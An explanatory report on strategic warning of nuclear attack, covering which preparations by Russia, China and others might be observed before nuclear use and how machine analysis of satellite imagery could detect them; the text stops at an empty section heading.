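# AI and strategic warning of nuclear attack: can machine analysis of an adversary's preparations give leaders more time?

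## What is strategic warning, and how does it differ from detecting missiles in flight?

Strategic warning is intelligence that an adversary may be preparing to attack, and it arrives hours, days or longer before any launch. For nuclear weapons, it rests on signs that forces are getting ready, such as warheads moving out of storage, mobile launchers leaving their garrisons and submarines putting to sea. Analysts look for these signs in satellite images, intercepted signals and human reports, and much of their work is inferring intentions. Tactical warning comes later, when different equipment detects missiles already in flight. It is accompanied by attack assessment, which involves working out how many missiles there are, where they will land and whether the alarm is false.

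Tactical warning, which comes from detecting missiles in flight, leaves a president minutes to decide. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, the US Congress called for a study of ways to lengthen the president's time to decide on nuclear use. Chambers, Warden and colleagues, who carried out the study at the Institute for Defense Analyses, report that the request reflected concerns about a launch on false warning and about miscalculation under pressure to respond quickly once an adversary has used nuclear weapons. Strategic warning, which comes from detecting an adversary's preparations for an attack, is another way to gain time. The hope is that machine analysis of imagery, signals and logistics could expose those preparations early enough to give leaders days instead of minutes. But an early, ambiguous warning could also persuade a leader to strike first.

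### From months to minutes

The table below gives times relative to launch for land-based missiles flying from Russia to the United States. The entries before launch are less precise than those after it, because physics doesn't determine how long a state takes to prepare.

| Time | Event | Kind of warning |
|---|---|---|
| Months to weeks before launch | Political warning: relations break down, leaders make threats, talks collapse | Strategic |
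| Days to hours before launch | Visible preparations: nuclear forces disperse and raise their alert level | Strategic |
| Zero | Launch | |
| Seconds to a few minutes after | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines | Tactical |
| About 10 minutes after | Ground radars confirm and track the missiles | Tactical |
| Within the minutes that remain | The president decides, probably in under ten minutes | |
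| Just under 30 minutes after | Impact | |

Leaders learn from political warning that war has become more likely, but nothing yet about weapons. Visible preparations are more specific. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, says that Cold War planners who spoke of strategic warning had in mind evidence such as the dispersal of nuclear forces and other signs of alerting. It adds that observers might miss or misread these signs.

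The time available is much more predictable after launch. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes a little under thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) gives a range of eight to 35 minutes for enemy missiles in general, depending on the trajectory. The shortest time fits a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast.

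### How attack assessment works

Assessment begins when American infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile's plume. This happens within seconds, according to Sankaran, or within minutes of liftoff, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly; to US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces; and to the Pentagon's command centre. Warning teams then give their commanders a first judgement of how confident they are that an attack is under way.

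The satellites can follow a missile only while its engines burn. After that, radar has to track it. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of how an American president would order a nuclear launch, describes five large warning radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. They have a range of about 3,000 miles and could identify an ICBM roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it was launched.

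Specialists call this double check dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes it as the use of two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Sun glare may resemble a rocket plume on an infrared sensor, but it will not also produce a radar track of an object on a ballistic path. If each system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely reporting an attack in some period, and their errors really were independent, the chance of both doing so together would be one in a million.

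That multiplication isn't valid when the error comes from people or computers further along the chain. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent residents an alert of an incoming ballistic missile. The military had detected no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a text message withdrawing the alert, according to Knight-Boyle. NORAD also had a false warning on 9 November 1979.

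Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calculates the time left for a decision by starting with the thirty-minute flight and subtracting the time crews need to launch, which is two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for missiles on submarines. (Knight-Boyle puts the submarines at about fifteen.) That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for everything else, including detecting and characterising the attack, reaching the president, explaining the options and sending the order. Waiting for radar takes about ten of those minutes. If the flight lasts only eight minutes, there is barely time for these steps. Experts whom Knight-Boyle cites estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes between first hearing of a possible attack and losing some of the ability to respond.

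Published accounts differ on whether a president would have to wait for the second sensor. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, write that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. Knight-Boyle writes that the president could hear of a possible attack just minutes after launch and could order a nuclear strike before the ground radars had provided any data. Knight-Boyle's account seems the safer guide to a real emergency, because neither source describes a procedure that requires a president to wait.

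Better software can do little about this. Sankaran judged that AI might bring only incremental gains in speed and quality to a warning system that is already heavily automated, and faster processing can't lengthen a missile's flight time. Any large increase in warning time has to come from the period before launch.

In 1958 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted Britain and the United States to agree on a procedure for consulting each other before launching nuclear retaliation. In a memorandum that the National Security Archive has published, Robert Fearey of the US State Department considered when there would be time to consult. If bombs were already falling, consultation would be neither possible nor necessary. If sensors showed an attack on its way, there "might be time". Fearey expected there to be time only if the Soviets attacked without nuclear weapons or if intelligence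 gave advance warning of a nuclear strike.

### A term with several meanings

Fearey's distinction matches the vocabulary of the period. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor 2023), a short study from the National Intelligence University, traces how American agencies have used the terms. During the Cold War, strategic warning meant notice that intelligence might give before an attack, ideally while the enemy was still preparing. Tactical warning meant notice that the enemy had begun hostilities, and it could come at any point from launch until the weapon reached its target. A 1979 directive from the Director of Central Intelligence assigned strategic warning to intelligence and left tactical warning to military operators.

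The terms have since changed meaning. Proctor finds that some recent definitions use "strategic warning" for threats six months to two years away and "tactical warning" for threats days to weeks away. Under those definitions, a report that an adversary's mobile missiles had left their bases four days before an attack would count as tactical warning, though a Cold War analyst would have called it strategic.

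Strategic Command's Instruction SI 534-16, by contrast, defines strategic warning as "a notification that enemy-initiated hostilities may be imminent". The instruction is a manual of missile-warning procedure dated September 2011 and may since have been superseded. Under the manual, intelligence sources are expected to supply this notification, which may come "minutes, hours, days, or longer before the start of hostilities". Hayes (2026) published the document in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* after a freedom-of-information request by the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation he directs. Hayes makes an objection first raised by Herb Lin, who reviewed his draft, that "imminent" covers two different things. One is the detection of a strategic missile attack, on a scale of minutes and tens of minutes, and the other is a judgement from a variety of mostly non-technical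 indicators that a major attack is about to occur, on a scale of hours and days at least. Hayes concludes that the manual "mashes these two concepts together".

The definition, read strictly, can be defended against this criticism. It counts time back from the start of hostilities, so even a notification that arrives "minutes" ahead would precede the launch. The problem is the rest of the manual, which is about satellites and radars and calls the missile warning they provide "strategic". There, "strategic" describes the weapon, a long-range missile aimed at North America rather than a short-range one aimed at troops in a regional war, and not how early the warning comes. The manual also requires strategic missile warning to be "unambiguous", a standard that radar and infrared together can come close to meeting but that intelligence about an adversary's preparations hardly ever will.

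The primer by Saltini and colleagues uses "strategic warning" mainly to mean detecting launches with sensors, which shows how far that usage has spread. Its chapter on the subject has headings for ground-based radars, space-based satellites and airborne detectors, and its examples are a missile-defence radar, a new constellation of infrared satellites and a radar aircraft. The chapter lists intelligence as a source and briefly mentions unusual activity in an adversary's military posture, but nearly all the detail concerns launches. Cortino and Murphy, writing for the same institute a year later, call the same network of satellites and radars an "early warning system".

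Saltini and colleagues expect AI to cut false positives and speed up the confirmation of threats in strategic warning systems. For missiles in flight, that would mean fewer false alarms and perhaps a gain of seconds or minutes. This doesn't show that a machine could recognise preparations for an attack several days beforehand, which is a different task with different data. From here on, "strategic warning" has its older meaning of intelligence about preparations before launch, and "tactical warning" covers everything from launch to impact.

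### Indicators, errors and the pressure to strike

Strategic warning relies on indicators, which are observable activities that become more likely if a state is preparing an attack. These activities can also have other causes. Launchers leave their bases for exercises, and forces raise their alert out of fear. Analysts therefore look for departures from a baseline, the normal pattern of activity at a site or in a force.

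Lead time runs from the first observable sign of preparation to the attack. Decision time is the part of it in which leaders have been warned and can still choose what to do. If crews begin loading warheads on Monday, analysts report it on Wednesday night and the attack comes on Friday night, the lead time is more than four days and the decision time is two days at most. Doubt inside the government shortens decision time further. Cynthia Grabo, one of the first scholars of the subject, held that warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows that it is a warning. John Bird, a former National Intelligence Officer for Warning, said that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment". Proctor, who quotes them both, notes that warning too early also causes trouble, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

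A warning system can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm by reporting attack preparations when there are none, or it can miss a warning by failing to report real preparations in time. Making the system more sensitive reduces missed warnings but, other things being equal, increases false alarms. SI 534-16 describes the same trade-off in missile warning. Regional commanders face missiles with short flight times, so they use what the manual calls "assured" warning, accepting more false reports in order to get reports as fast as possible. For an attack on North America, avoiding false reports takes priority over speed, because a false report could contribute to a decision about nuclear war. According to the manual, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but cannot reduce it to zero.

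Such errors are dangerous because leaders might respond with launch on warning, which means firing nuclear forces after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) divides this into early detection, a quick presidential decision and rapid launch by the commanders of the forces. Once launched, neither ICBMs nor submarine missiles can be called back. Official documents also use the term "launch under attack", which is what the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) calls current American policy. During the Cold War, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically. A directive of President Reagan's said that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners unsure whether it might use it.

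Preemption means striking first in the belief that the other side is about to strike. It depends on strategic warning, just as launch on warning depends on tactical warning. The first integrated American nuclear war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, contained options for both preemption and retaliation. The National Security Archive wrote in 2019 that the plans still included a preemptive option.

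Crisis stability means that, in a crisis, neither side would gain by striking first and neither fears that the other will. At a briefing on the consequences of nuclear war, President Kennedy heard an estimate of 30 million American deaths and injuries, higher than any he had heard before. He said afterward that, given what Moscow could still do in reply, preemption was "not possible for us", which is close to the first condition. The second condition is less secure because a state with missiles in fixed silos may expect to lose them unless it fires them in time. How much that state fears an attack depends on what its leaders believe the other side is preparing, and much of that belief comes from strategic warning.

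## What visible preparations come before nuclear use?

How much an observer can see before a nuclear attack depends mostly on how ready the attacker's weapons already are. Russia stores the warheads for its shorter-range weapons in guarded depots. To use one, it must open a bunker, load the warhead onto a vehicle, move it to a missile and attach it, which gives analysts plenty to look for. Its long-range missiles in silos and submarines already carry their warheads and can launch within minutes, so analysts watching the silos would have almost nothing to look for.

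### From the depot to the launcher

*Lock them Up* (Podvig and Serrat, 2017), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the most detailed public account of how Russian warheads would move from storage to military units. The Russian defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate has custody of the warheads. It runs twelve national-level storage sites and, Podvig and Serrat believe, 34 smaller base-level depots, some of them several hundred kilometres from the national site that supplies them. Warheads for shorter-range weapons are normally kept at the national sites. In a "threatening period", a Russian term for the approach of war, the directorate would move them to the base depots, which can hold them while leaders decide what to do next. In a genuine crisis, its mobile teams could bypass the depots, take the warheads straight to the units by truck, and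 perhaps by rail or air, and arm the missiles in the field.

The stop matters a great deal for warning, because a warhead that pauses at a base depot has left storage well before anyone could fire it. Podvig described this slower version in *Ukraine war*, a South China Morning Post article from October 2022, when Western governments were looking for signs that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. He said weapons would leave storage and go elsewhere, "for days if necessary", and satellites or other means would detect the movement. The article put the possible warning at hours or even days. A direct delivery would give warning closer to hours.

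A warhead convoy is conspicuous. According to The Economist's *Nukespotting*, it would consist of guarded trains or lorries, with fire engines and special recovery vehicles, and would probably bring more electronic chatter and unusual activity in the units due to receive the weapons. Analysts also know where to look for one. Permanent warhead stores are easy to identify by their security perimeter, hardened bunkers and support systems, according to UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, an account of a trial inspection.

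Finding out whether a bunker holds weapons is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Upgrades Western Nuclear Weapons Storage Sites* includes satellite images that show considerable activity at a site near Tver, but analysts could not tell from them whether weapons were inside. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example, the depot at Asipovichy in Belarus. Its conversion since 2023 includes a four-layered perimeter, mounds for air defences and a rail line that was nearly finished by March 2026. Railway tenders refer to an "iodine prophylaxis site" in a nearby village, a precaution against released radiation. President Lukashenko says that Belarus already hosts dozens of Russian warheads, but after three years of images and procurement records, Kristensen and colleagues still find no conclusive public evidence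 that any are there. Governments have better satellites and informants, so they may know more.

Even a confirmed movement of real warheads would not show why they were moved. Russia reportedly moved nuclear weapons from national-level to base-level sites in an exercise in February 2013, and Podvig and Serrat think such a transfer could also serve as a signal in a situation short of an open crisis. Base-level sites probably also receive warheads from long-range missiles during maintenance.

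Mating, the fitting of a warhead to its missile, comes later and may leave only hours before an attack. It is also harder to see, because crews can do it indoors or under cover. For a Russian bomber, crews would probably drive the warheads several kilometres from storage to the airfield, attach them to cruise missiles there and deliver the missiles to the aircraft. The drive is the step a satellite might detect.

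### The main preparations compared

The times below for stored warheads and for bombers come from published estimates. The other times are inferences from how each step works and are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Any of these steps may happen much earlier, or not at all.

| Preparation | What could reveal it | Rough time before use | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
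| Warheads leaving storage | Optical and radar satellites, signals, informants | Hours to days | Exercises, maintenance, political signalling |
| Mating warheads to missiles | Informants, signals; imagery only if done in the open | Minutes to hours | Training with dummy warheads, routine servicing |
| Mobile launchers leaving garrison | Optical and radar satellites, signals, videos posted online | Hours to days | Exercises, building work, protection from attack |
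| Submarines putting to sea | Images of piers, underwater sensors, allied patrols | Days to weeks | Patrols, sea trials, missile tests |
| Bombers armed or dispersed | Images of airfields, signals, informants | Hours to days | Conventional raids, patrols, escape from drones |
| Leaders relocating | Informants, signals, flight-tracking data | Hours to days | Official travel, drills, fear of being attacked |
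| Changes in communications | Signals | Minutes to days | Exercises, new equipment, faults |
| Civil defence | Informants, news, public tenders | Days to months | Preparation for accidents or conventional bombing |
| Logistics | Images of railways and depots, commercial records, informants | Days to months | Construction, modernisation, conventional war |

Optical satellites need daylight and clear skies. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, so they are useful for following vehicles, but their images are harder to read. Signals intelligence can detect a change in the volume or pattern of messages even when nobody can decipher them. None of these sources shows intentions directly, and a human source who knows them may have no safe way to report in time.

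### Launchers, submarines and bombers

Mobile launchers are harder to destroy once they leave their garrisons. A state might move them because it is about to strike and expects retaliation, but it would want the same protection just as much if it feared being struck, so the move alone is not clear evidence of a coming attack. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) counts 198 mobile missiles among Russia's 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs. Leaving the garrison doesn't arm these missiles, because Russian crews install the warheads when a missile goes onto its launcher.

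Kristensen and colleagues report that some Russian garrisons don't have room for all their new support vehicles, so vehicles stand outside under camouflage nets, and that unfinished building work has forced entire units onto temporary tarmac. An analyst who didn't know this was normal might take the nets for concealment before an attack. Russia has deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five mobile missile divisions to cover their manoeuvres, possibly by blinding spy satellites.

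Submarines are hard to follow once they dive, but they can easily be counted at the pier. Russia has 13 that carry ballistic missiles, and usually one or two of each class are out of service, so it would stand out against a fairly steady pattern if the piers suddenly emptied. Unusual voyages by single boats are weaker evidence, and no attack followed in two reported cases. In April 2023 the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, described Russian submarines taking "strange routes" around Britain. In September 2025 Japan's navy spotted a Borei-class missile submarine in the La Perouse Strait for the first time.

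Bombers give more warning. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russian bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons and that arming them would take hours or days. They estimate that around 200 bomber weapons may be at two air bases, Engels and Ukrainka, with the rest in central storage. These storage arrangements fit their account better than the South China Morning Post's article, which counts bombers among the weapons that Russia keeps ready to fire in minutes.

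Activity visible on the airfield is still ambiguous. These bombers can carry the conventional Kh-101 cruise missile or its nuclear version, the Kh-102, and Russia has fired the Kh-101 from them in Syria and Ukraine. Dispersal has become ambiguous as well. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked five Russian air bases and destroyed seven Tu-95 heavy bombers. Since then satellite images have shown most of the remaining Tu-95s gathered at Ukrainka, in the far east, and the newer Tu-160s scattered among several bases. Such scattering would once have worried any Western analyst. Now the obvious explanation is that Russia is protecting its bombers from further attacks, and that explanation would remain just as plausible if Russia later scattered them for another reason.

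### Leaders, communications and supplies

The other preparations reveal less about particular weapons, but a government would find some of them hard to avoid. Leaders who expect retaliation need a safe place to command from. Analysts believe that only Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff have the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch, so it would be very useful to know where those three people are. An American president might go to the bunker under the White House or board an E-4B airborne command post. Either country's leaders might also relocate because they feared an attack, so relocation is poor evidence that they intend to launch one.

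More radio traffic may mean that units are getting ready, but less traffic may mean the same if commanders have switched to cables or couriers. Civil-defence and logistics preparations take longer. The iodine site near Asipovichy is the sort of measure that might appear on a civil-defence watch list, but its most likely explanation is a storage depot rather than a coming attack. New railheads and housing for the depot's staff show where a state could keep warheads years from now, so they are better evidence of a change in posture than of when a war might start.

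*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a hypothetical crisis with several visible preparations. After months of cyber attacks and the collapse of diplomacy, Russia disperses mobile ICBMs and moves aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons closer to the front. Intruders break into NATO's command networks. American satellites then detect heat that might come from missiles being readied, though nothing has launched. In a real crisis, the signs might not arrive in such a clear order, and an attacker seeking surprise might choose not to disperse its missiles.

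### Readiness in peacetime

The United States and Russia keep the most weapons ready, with around 1,770 deployed warheads each, according to figures cited in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The Odessa Journal's *SIPRI*, a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for January 2026, puts the world total at 4,012 deployed warheads. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them were on ballistic missiles at high alert. The steps in the upper half of the table are already complete for those weapons.

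American bombs in Europe are not on alert in this sense, but preparing them for use would produce few visible signs. As of 2017, according to Podvig and Serrat, the bombs were stored in underground vaults inside the aircraft shelters, up to four to a vault. A crew could raise a bomb and load it without leaving the shelter, and the US Air Force said that storing the bombs this way reduced "the overall intelligence signature". Incirlik in Turkey was an exception because it had no aircraft assigned to deliver its bombs, so American planes would first have had to fly in.

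Russia's shorter-range weapons offer much more to watch, at least for now. In December 2024 President Putin spoke of keeping non-strategic nuclear forces "on constant alert". It was unclear whether he meant only the launchers or the warheads as well. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia normally keeps warheads on these launchers. If it began to, analysts would lose the warning they could get from seeing warheads moved from depots to launchers.

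*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers, at regional sites and in a hardened central store in the Qinling mountains. Special units at each missile base manage the warheads and would coordinate their transfer to the brigades by road and rail. In a report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China described its posture as "a moderate level of alert", which its leaders would raise under nuclear threat.

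Analysts have described six stages that Chinese forces would pass through before a nuclear launch. The first is everyday readiness. In the second, missile bases speed up their preparations and tighten security. In the third, they bring ground crews and air defences to maximum readiness, which an outside observer might well notice. The fourth gives certain base commanders authority to launch once a formal order reaches them. This changes nothing on the ground, so only someone with access to the messages could detect it. In the fifth, a preparatory order with precise timing sends mobile launchers into their launch sites. This movement is probably the easiest thing to photograph, but the only stage after it is the formal order to fire.

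China's new silos may remove many of these visible preparations. China has built 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles in three desert fields, and the Pentagon says that more than 100 probably now hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial companies and found no widespread loading, but they don't take this as proof that no loading happened. If the Pentagon is right, commercial satellites missed about a hundred large operations at sites that specialists were already watching.

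The same imagery showed covers appearing over more than 30 silos in the field at Yumen in April and May 2024, which looked suspicious. The covers were too low for crews to load missiles beneath them. Most likely, China was repairing or replacing defective lids after corruption had left some silos unable to open properly.

It is unknown whether the missiles in the silos carry warheads. The Yumen and Hami silo fields both have underground installations nearby that could store warheads, and brigade staff probably attach the warheads on site. If so, the warheads would travel a few kilometres instead of a long way by rail. The Pentagon believes that China wants an "early warning counterstrike" posture, its version of launch on warning. It also reported that China fired several ICBMs in quick succession in a December 2024 test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile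 Silos, Claims Continuity*. Richter and Tom (2026) add in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that China probably lacks the double check by independent sensors that American missile warning relies on.

Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious. Silos and fast-launch drills could equally serve to protect the force in a crisis, and they doubt that Xi Jinping, after purging the missile force's leaders, would normally give it warheads. Present evidence still suggests that most Chinese warheads would be moved before use, though some might not need to be.

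The DF-26, a mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China has around 300 launchers and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for it, so most of the launchers probably have conventional missions. According to some accounts, crews can swap one kind of warhead for the other even after the missile is on its launcher. In March 2022 about 24 of these launchers took part in an exercise on a string of pads along a valley road. Satellites can record such a deployment in detail without showing which warheads the missiles would carry in a war.

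India, Pakistan and North Korea also mix nuclear and conventional weapons on medium- or intermediate-range missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues are less confident in their estimates for these countries than for China. Analysts have long believed that India and Pakistan keep most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which would make movement out of storage a useful sign there too. But Pakistan and North Korea are small compared with Russia or China, and shorter drives leave less time to notice the movement. India and Pakistan have also fought large conventional exchanges, during which missile units would be active for non-nuclear reasons. North Korea's Hwasong-11 very probably has a nuclear role at home, but Russia has fired the same missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads. Commercial companies regularly photograph North Korea's nuclear facilities, which helps analysts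 establish what normal activity looks like at those sites but does little to reveal a launcher hidden elsewhere.

### Attack with little or no visible preparation

Lead time also depends on how many weapons the attacker wants to use. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia could now raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by adding stored warheads to its missiles and bombers. Loading the bombers would take hours or days, filling the submarines' missiles could take months, and changing the load on every ICBM could take several years. A state that wanted to use its whole arsenal would therefore give long notice. But Russia already has about 1,600 warheads on its long-range missiles, and it could order an attack with those on alert without moving a vehicle.

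An attack without preparation would leave the attacker's bombers on their airfields and many of its mobile launchers in their garages, exposed to retaliation. That risk is the main reason to expect some preparation even from a force on alert, and the steps that reduce it are often visible. How much of that risk a leader would accept for the sake of surprise is a matter of judgement. In most accounts, nuclear use would grow out of a crisis or a conventional war. Kristensen and colleagues, for example, think a nuclear attack on China is unlikely to come out of the blue. Leaders would then have political warning that war was close, but the specific signs of a nuclear strike might be missing or lost among thousands of conventional movements.

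Preparations for a very small strike may be harder to detect in time. In 2022 Mark Cancian, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Times of Israel he was confident the United States would see any Russian preparations to use nuclear weapons. Newman (2022), in *How the World Will Know If Russia Is Preparing to Launch*, called the available signals robust, though not infallible. But The Moscow Times (2022), relaying a report by Politico, wrote that American officials feared they would detect a strike with a small tactical weapon too late.

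The disagreement is largely about scale. If Russia moved dozens of warheads, or wanted the West to see it move one, the optimists would very likely be right. The officials' worry seems well founded for a strike with a single warhead that Russia tried to hide. Russian units have fired Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, throughout the war in Ukraine, so an Iskander crew preparing to launch is a common sight. Only the delivery of the nuclear warhead would be unusual. If Russia had sent it to a base depot during an earlier exercise and quietly left it there, the most visible step would already be over when the crisis began.

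### Cold War indicator lists

Western intelligence services began listing signs like these soon after the Second World War. In 1948 American and British analysts were compiling long lists of threatening activity, and by the 1950s such lists were central to warning. Grabo defined an indicator list as "a compilation of projected, anticipated or hypothetical actions". Analysts worked out what an enemy would have to do before attacking, wrote down each step and asked collectors to look for it. They judged the reports against the baseline, and American warning messages have used green, yellow and red to show the result.

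The most useful warning signs are steps that an attacker can't easily skip and seldom takes for other reasons. Moving warheads out of a depot comes fairly close to meeting both conditions for a force that stores them there. Dispersing launchers meets neither condition. In the 1960s, American analysts also had to decide which event a set of signs pointed to. The possibilities included a premeditated surprise attack, preemption, limited war, a diplomatic crisis with no military intent, and the use of troops against dissent at home. Several of these would begin with the same rail movements and alerts.

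A National Indications Center with about 30 staff ran the American warning system from 1954. It published weekly warning reports and could pass messages to the White House. In 1968 it failed to warn of the Warsaw Pact invasion of Czechoslovakia, partly because it assumed that Moscow would not intervene again as it had in Hungary in 1956. A longer list of indicators would not have corrected this assumption, because it was about Soviet intentions.

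The Warsaw Pact Early Warning Indicator Project was a highly classified American and allied effort to identify activities that would precede a Soviet nuclear attack. The Soviet Union had a counterpart that watched the West. The National Intelligence Officer for Warning sent a memorandum about the project, dated 1 February 1985, to the CIA's director of Soviet analysis. Only two of its 58 pages are legible in the public version, and they don't show which indicators the analysts chose. Nobody outside government can therefore check how many of those indicators would also have appeared during the Pact's ordinary exercises.

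## How can machines find and combine signs of nuclear preparation?

Machines can do much of the watching that people did using Cold War indicator lists. Software can compare a new satellite image of a depot with hundreds of older ones, pick out a line of lorries that wasn't there before and request another image, but it is much harder to establish why the lorries came.

Imagine eight heavy vehicles drive up to a Russian warhead depot one night: six lorries, a fire engine and a recovery vehicle. They stand outside a bunker for three hours and then leave. The numbers in this example are invented, but each step in finding the convoy has a counterpart in published research or in systems the American government uses.

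### Photographing the convoy

Imaging satellites in low orbit pass over any one place in a few minutes, so their chance of seeing a brief event depends on the revisit time, the interval between passes. If satellites pass over the depot every six hours, the chance that a pass falls within the convoy's three-hour stop is one in two. If cloud or darkness spoils half of the passes, the chance drops to one in four. Hourly passes would give three chances to see the convoy, and if each had an even chance of failing, all three would fail one time in eight. The true failure rate would be higher, because cloud that spoils one image will often still be there an hour later.

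Radar satellites would avoid those failures, but if crews loaded the warheads under a roof, any satellite would show only vehicles arriving and leaving. How well an image shows those vehicles also depends on its resolution. With one-metre pixels, a lorry 10 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers about 25 pixels, enough to show that a vehicle is there but seldom what kind. With 30-centimetre pixels, about the best that commercial satellites offer, the same lorry covers nearly 280.

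The supply of satellite images is growing fast. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the American government, expects its data intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, as its director told Congress in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* (2026). More satellites will shorten the gaps in coverage but won't eliminate them. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that agency officials warned in May 2026 that continuous, real-time insight is still out of reach.

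### Finding the vehicles in the image

A supervised detector is a neural network that can search images for particular objects. It learns from pictures in which people have marked the objects they want it to find. During training, a program compares the network's output with these marks and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Given a new image, the network draws a box around each object it detects, with a label such as "lorry" and a confidence score. Operators choose the score above which a detection counts. Raising this threshold can reduce false detections, but it can also cause the system to miss more vehicles.

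*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes a University of Missouri trial of this approach across about 88,640 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The team searched for missile sites, most of which have a recognisable ring of launch pads. They had only 94 Chinese examples from outside the area to train on, but turned these into almost 900,000 by rotating, mirroring and shifting each picture and making black-and-white copies.

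The network examined 19.7 million overlapping squares of land and gave about 9,300 of them a confidence score of at least 99 per cent. Another program grouped neighbouring detections into 2,079 candidate sites for people to check. The list included 15 of the 16 real sites in the area. Nearly all the candidates were therefore false, even though each came from squares that scored at least 99 per cent, which shows that a network's confidence score is not the probability that the object is there.

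A later processing step can discard a correct detection, as happened with the site missing from the list. The detector scored it at 99.999 per cent, but the grouping program removed it as a stray because no neighbouring square scored highly.

Four people with no experience of satellite images checked the list in an average of 42 minutes. Three students with more experience, searching by eye, needed about 57 hours for the same area. Both groups scored about 90 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed sites and false detections. The software made the human work 81 times faster. But the computers first had to run for about 13 hours, so the whole search took about 14 hours instead of 57, not counting the day or so it took to train the network. One of the novices still rejected four genuine sites that the software had listed.

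Those were fixed sites in archive imagery, and a convoy is harder to find. Marcum and colleagues caution that a single image often can't show whether a missile site is in use, because launchers move between sites or sit hidden in nearby buildings. *Broad area search and detection of surface-to-air missile sites* (Cannaday, 2020) improved this kind of search by combining detections of the smaller objects that make up a site. The same idea would suit a convoy, because six lorries travelling with a fire engine and a recovery vehicle are much more distinctive than one lorry on its own.

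### What current systems can do

Recent work on natural disasters comes closer to the problem at the depot because it compares images from before and after an event. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, built SIREN, a system that finds buildings and roads in the earlier image. Trained classifiers then use both images to classify each building as damaged or undamaged and each road as blocked or clear. A short program combines the results, for example by counting the damaged buildings that have no clear road nearby. An analyst could write a similar program to count the heavy vehicles that are within 200 metres of a bunker and were absent from the previous image.

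Across 15 disasters, SIREN counted more accurately than four specialised image models and two general ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. On questions that combined several conditions, its average error was 8 to 29 per cent lower than the best competitor's. For destroyed homes, the best competitor was Claude, which was more accurate than all four specialised models despite having no special training. Its average error was 0.49 buildings per pair of images, compared with SIREN's 0.37.

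SIREN would take 1.6 minutes to answer eight such questions about 100 square kilometres, Claude about an hour and a half, and GPT-6.1 Sol about four hours. The difference would matter a great deal in a search for hidden launchers across a province, but hardly at all for a known depot covering a few square kilometres, where it comes to minutes.

SIREN also did better than the specialised models on three disasters that were absent from its training data, which is encouraging because a warning system would have to recognise something new. But warhead convoys would probably be harder to spot than collapsed houses, because they are smaller and soon gone. Researchers also have plenty of labelled pictures of collapsed houses, while few of warhead convoys are likely to exist outside governments. Gupta and colleagues also note that early mistakes carry into later steps. If the detector misses a building,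 every later count leaves it out.

As recently as March, general models were weak at locating objects in overhead images. *GeoSolver* (2026), published that month, measured the overlap between the box a model drew and the correct box, as a share of their combined area. Commercial models typically averaged less than 15 per cent. GeoSolver, a specialised model, reached at least 75 per cent for 68.2 per cent of the objects in one test.

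Models have also struggled to count objects. In *RRS-10K* (2026), a July benchmark of rare overhead scenes, GPT-5.4 correctly answered about 86 per cent of questions on whether an object was present, but the best model at counting, a version of Qwen3, was right only 63.5 per cent of the time. Newer models have probably improved on both results. The gap still matters for the convoy, because a model could correctly report lorries at the depot but get their number wrong, and the next step relies on that number.

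### Comparing the count with the baseline

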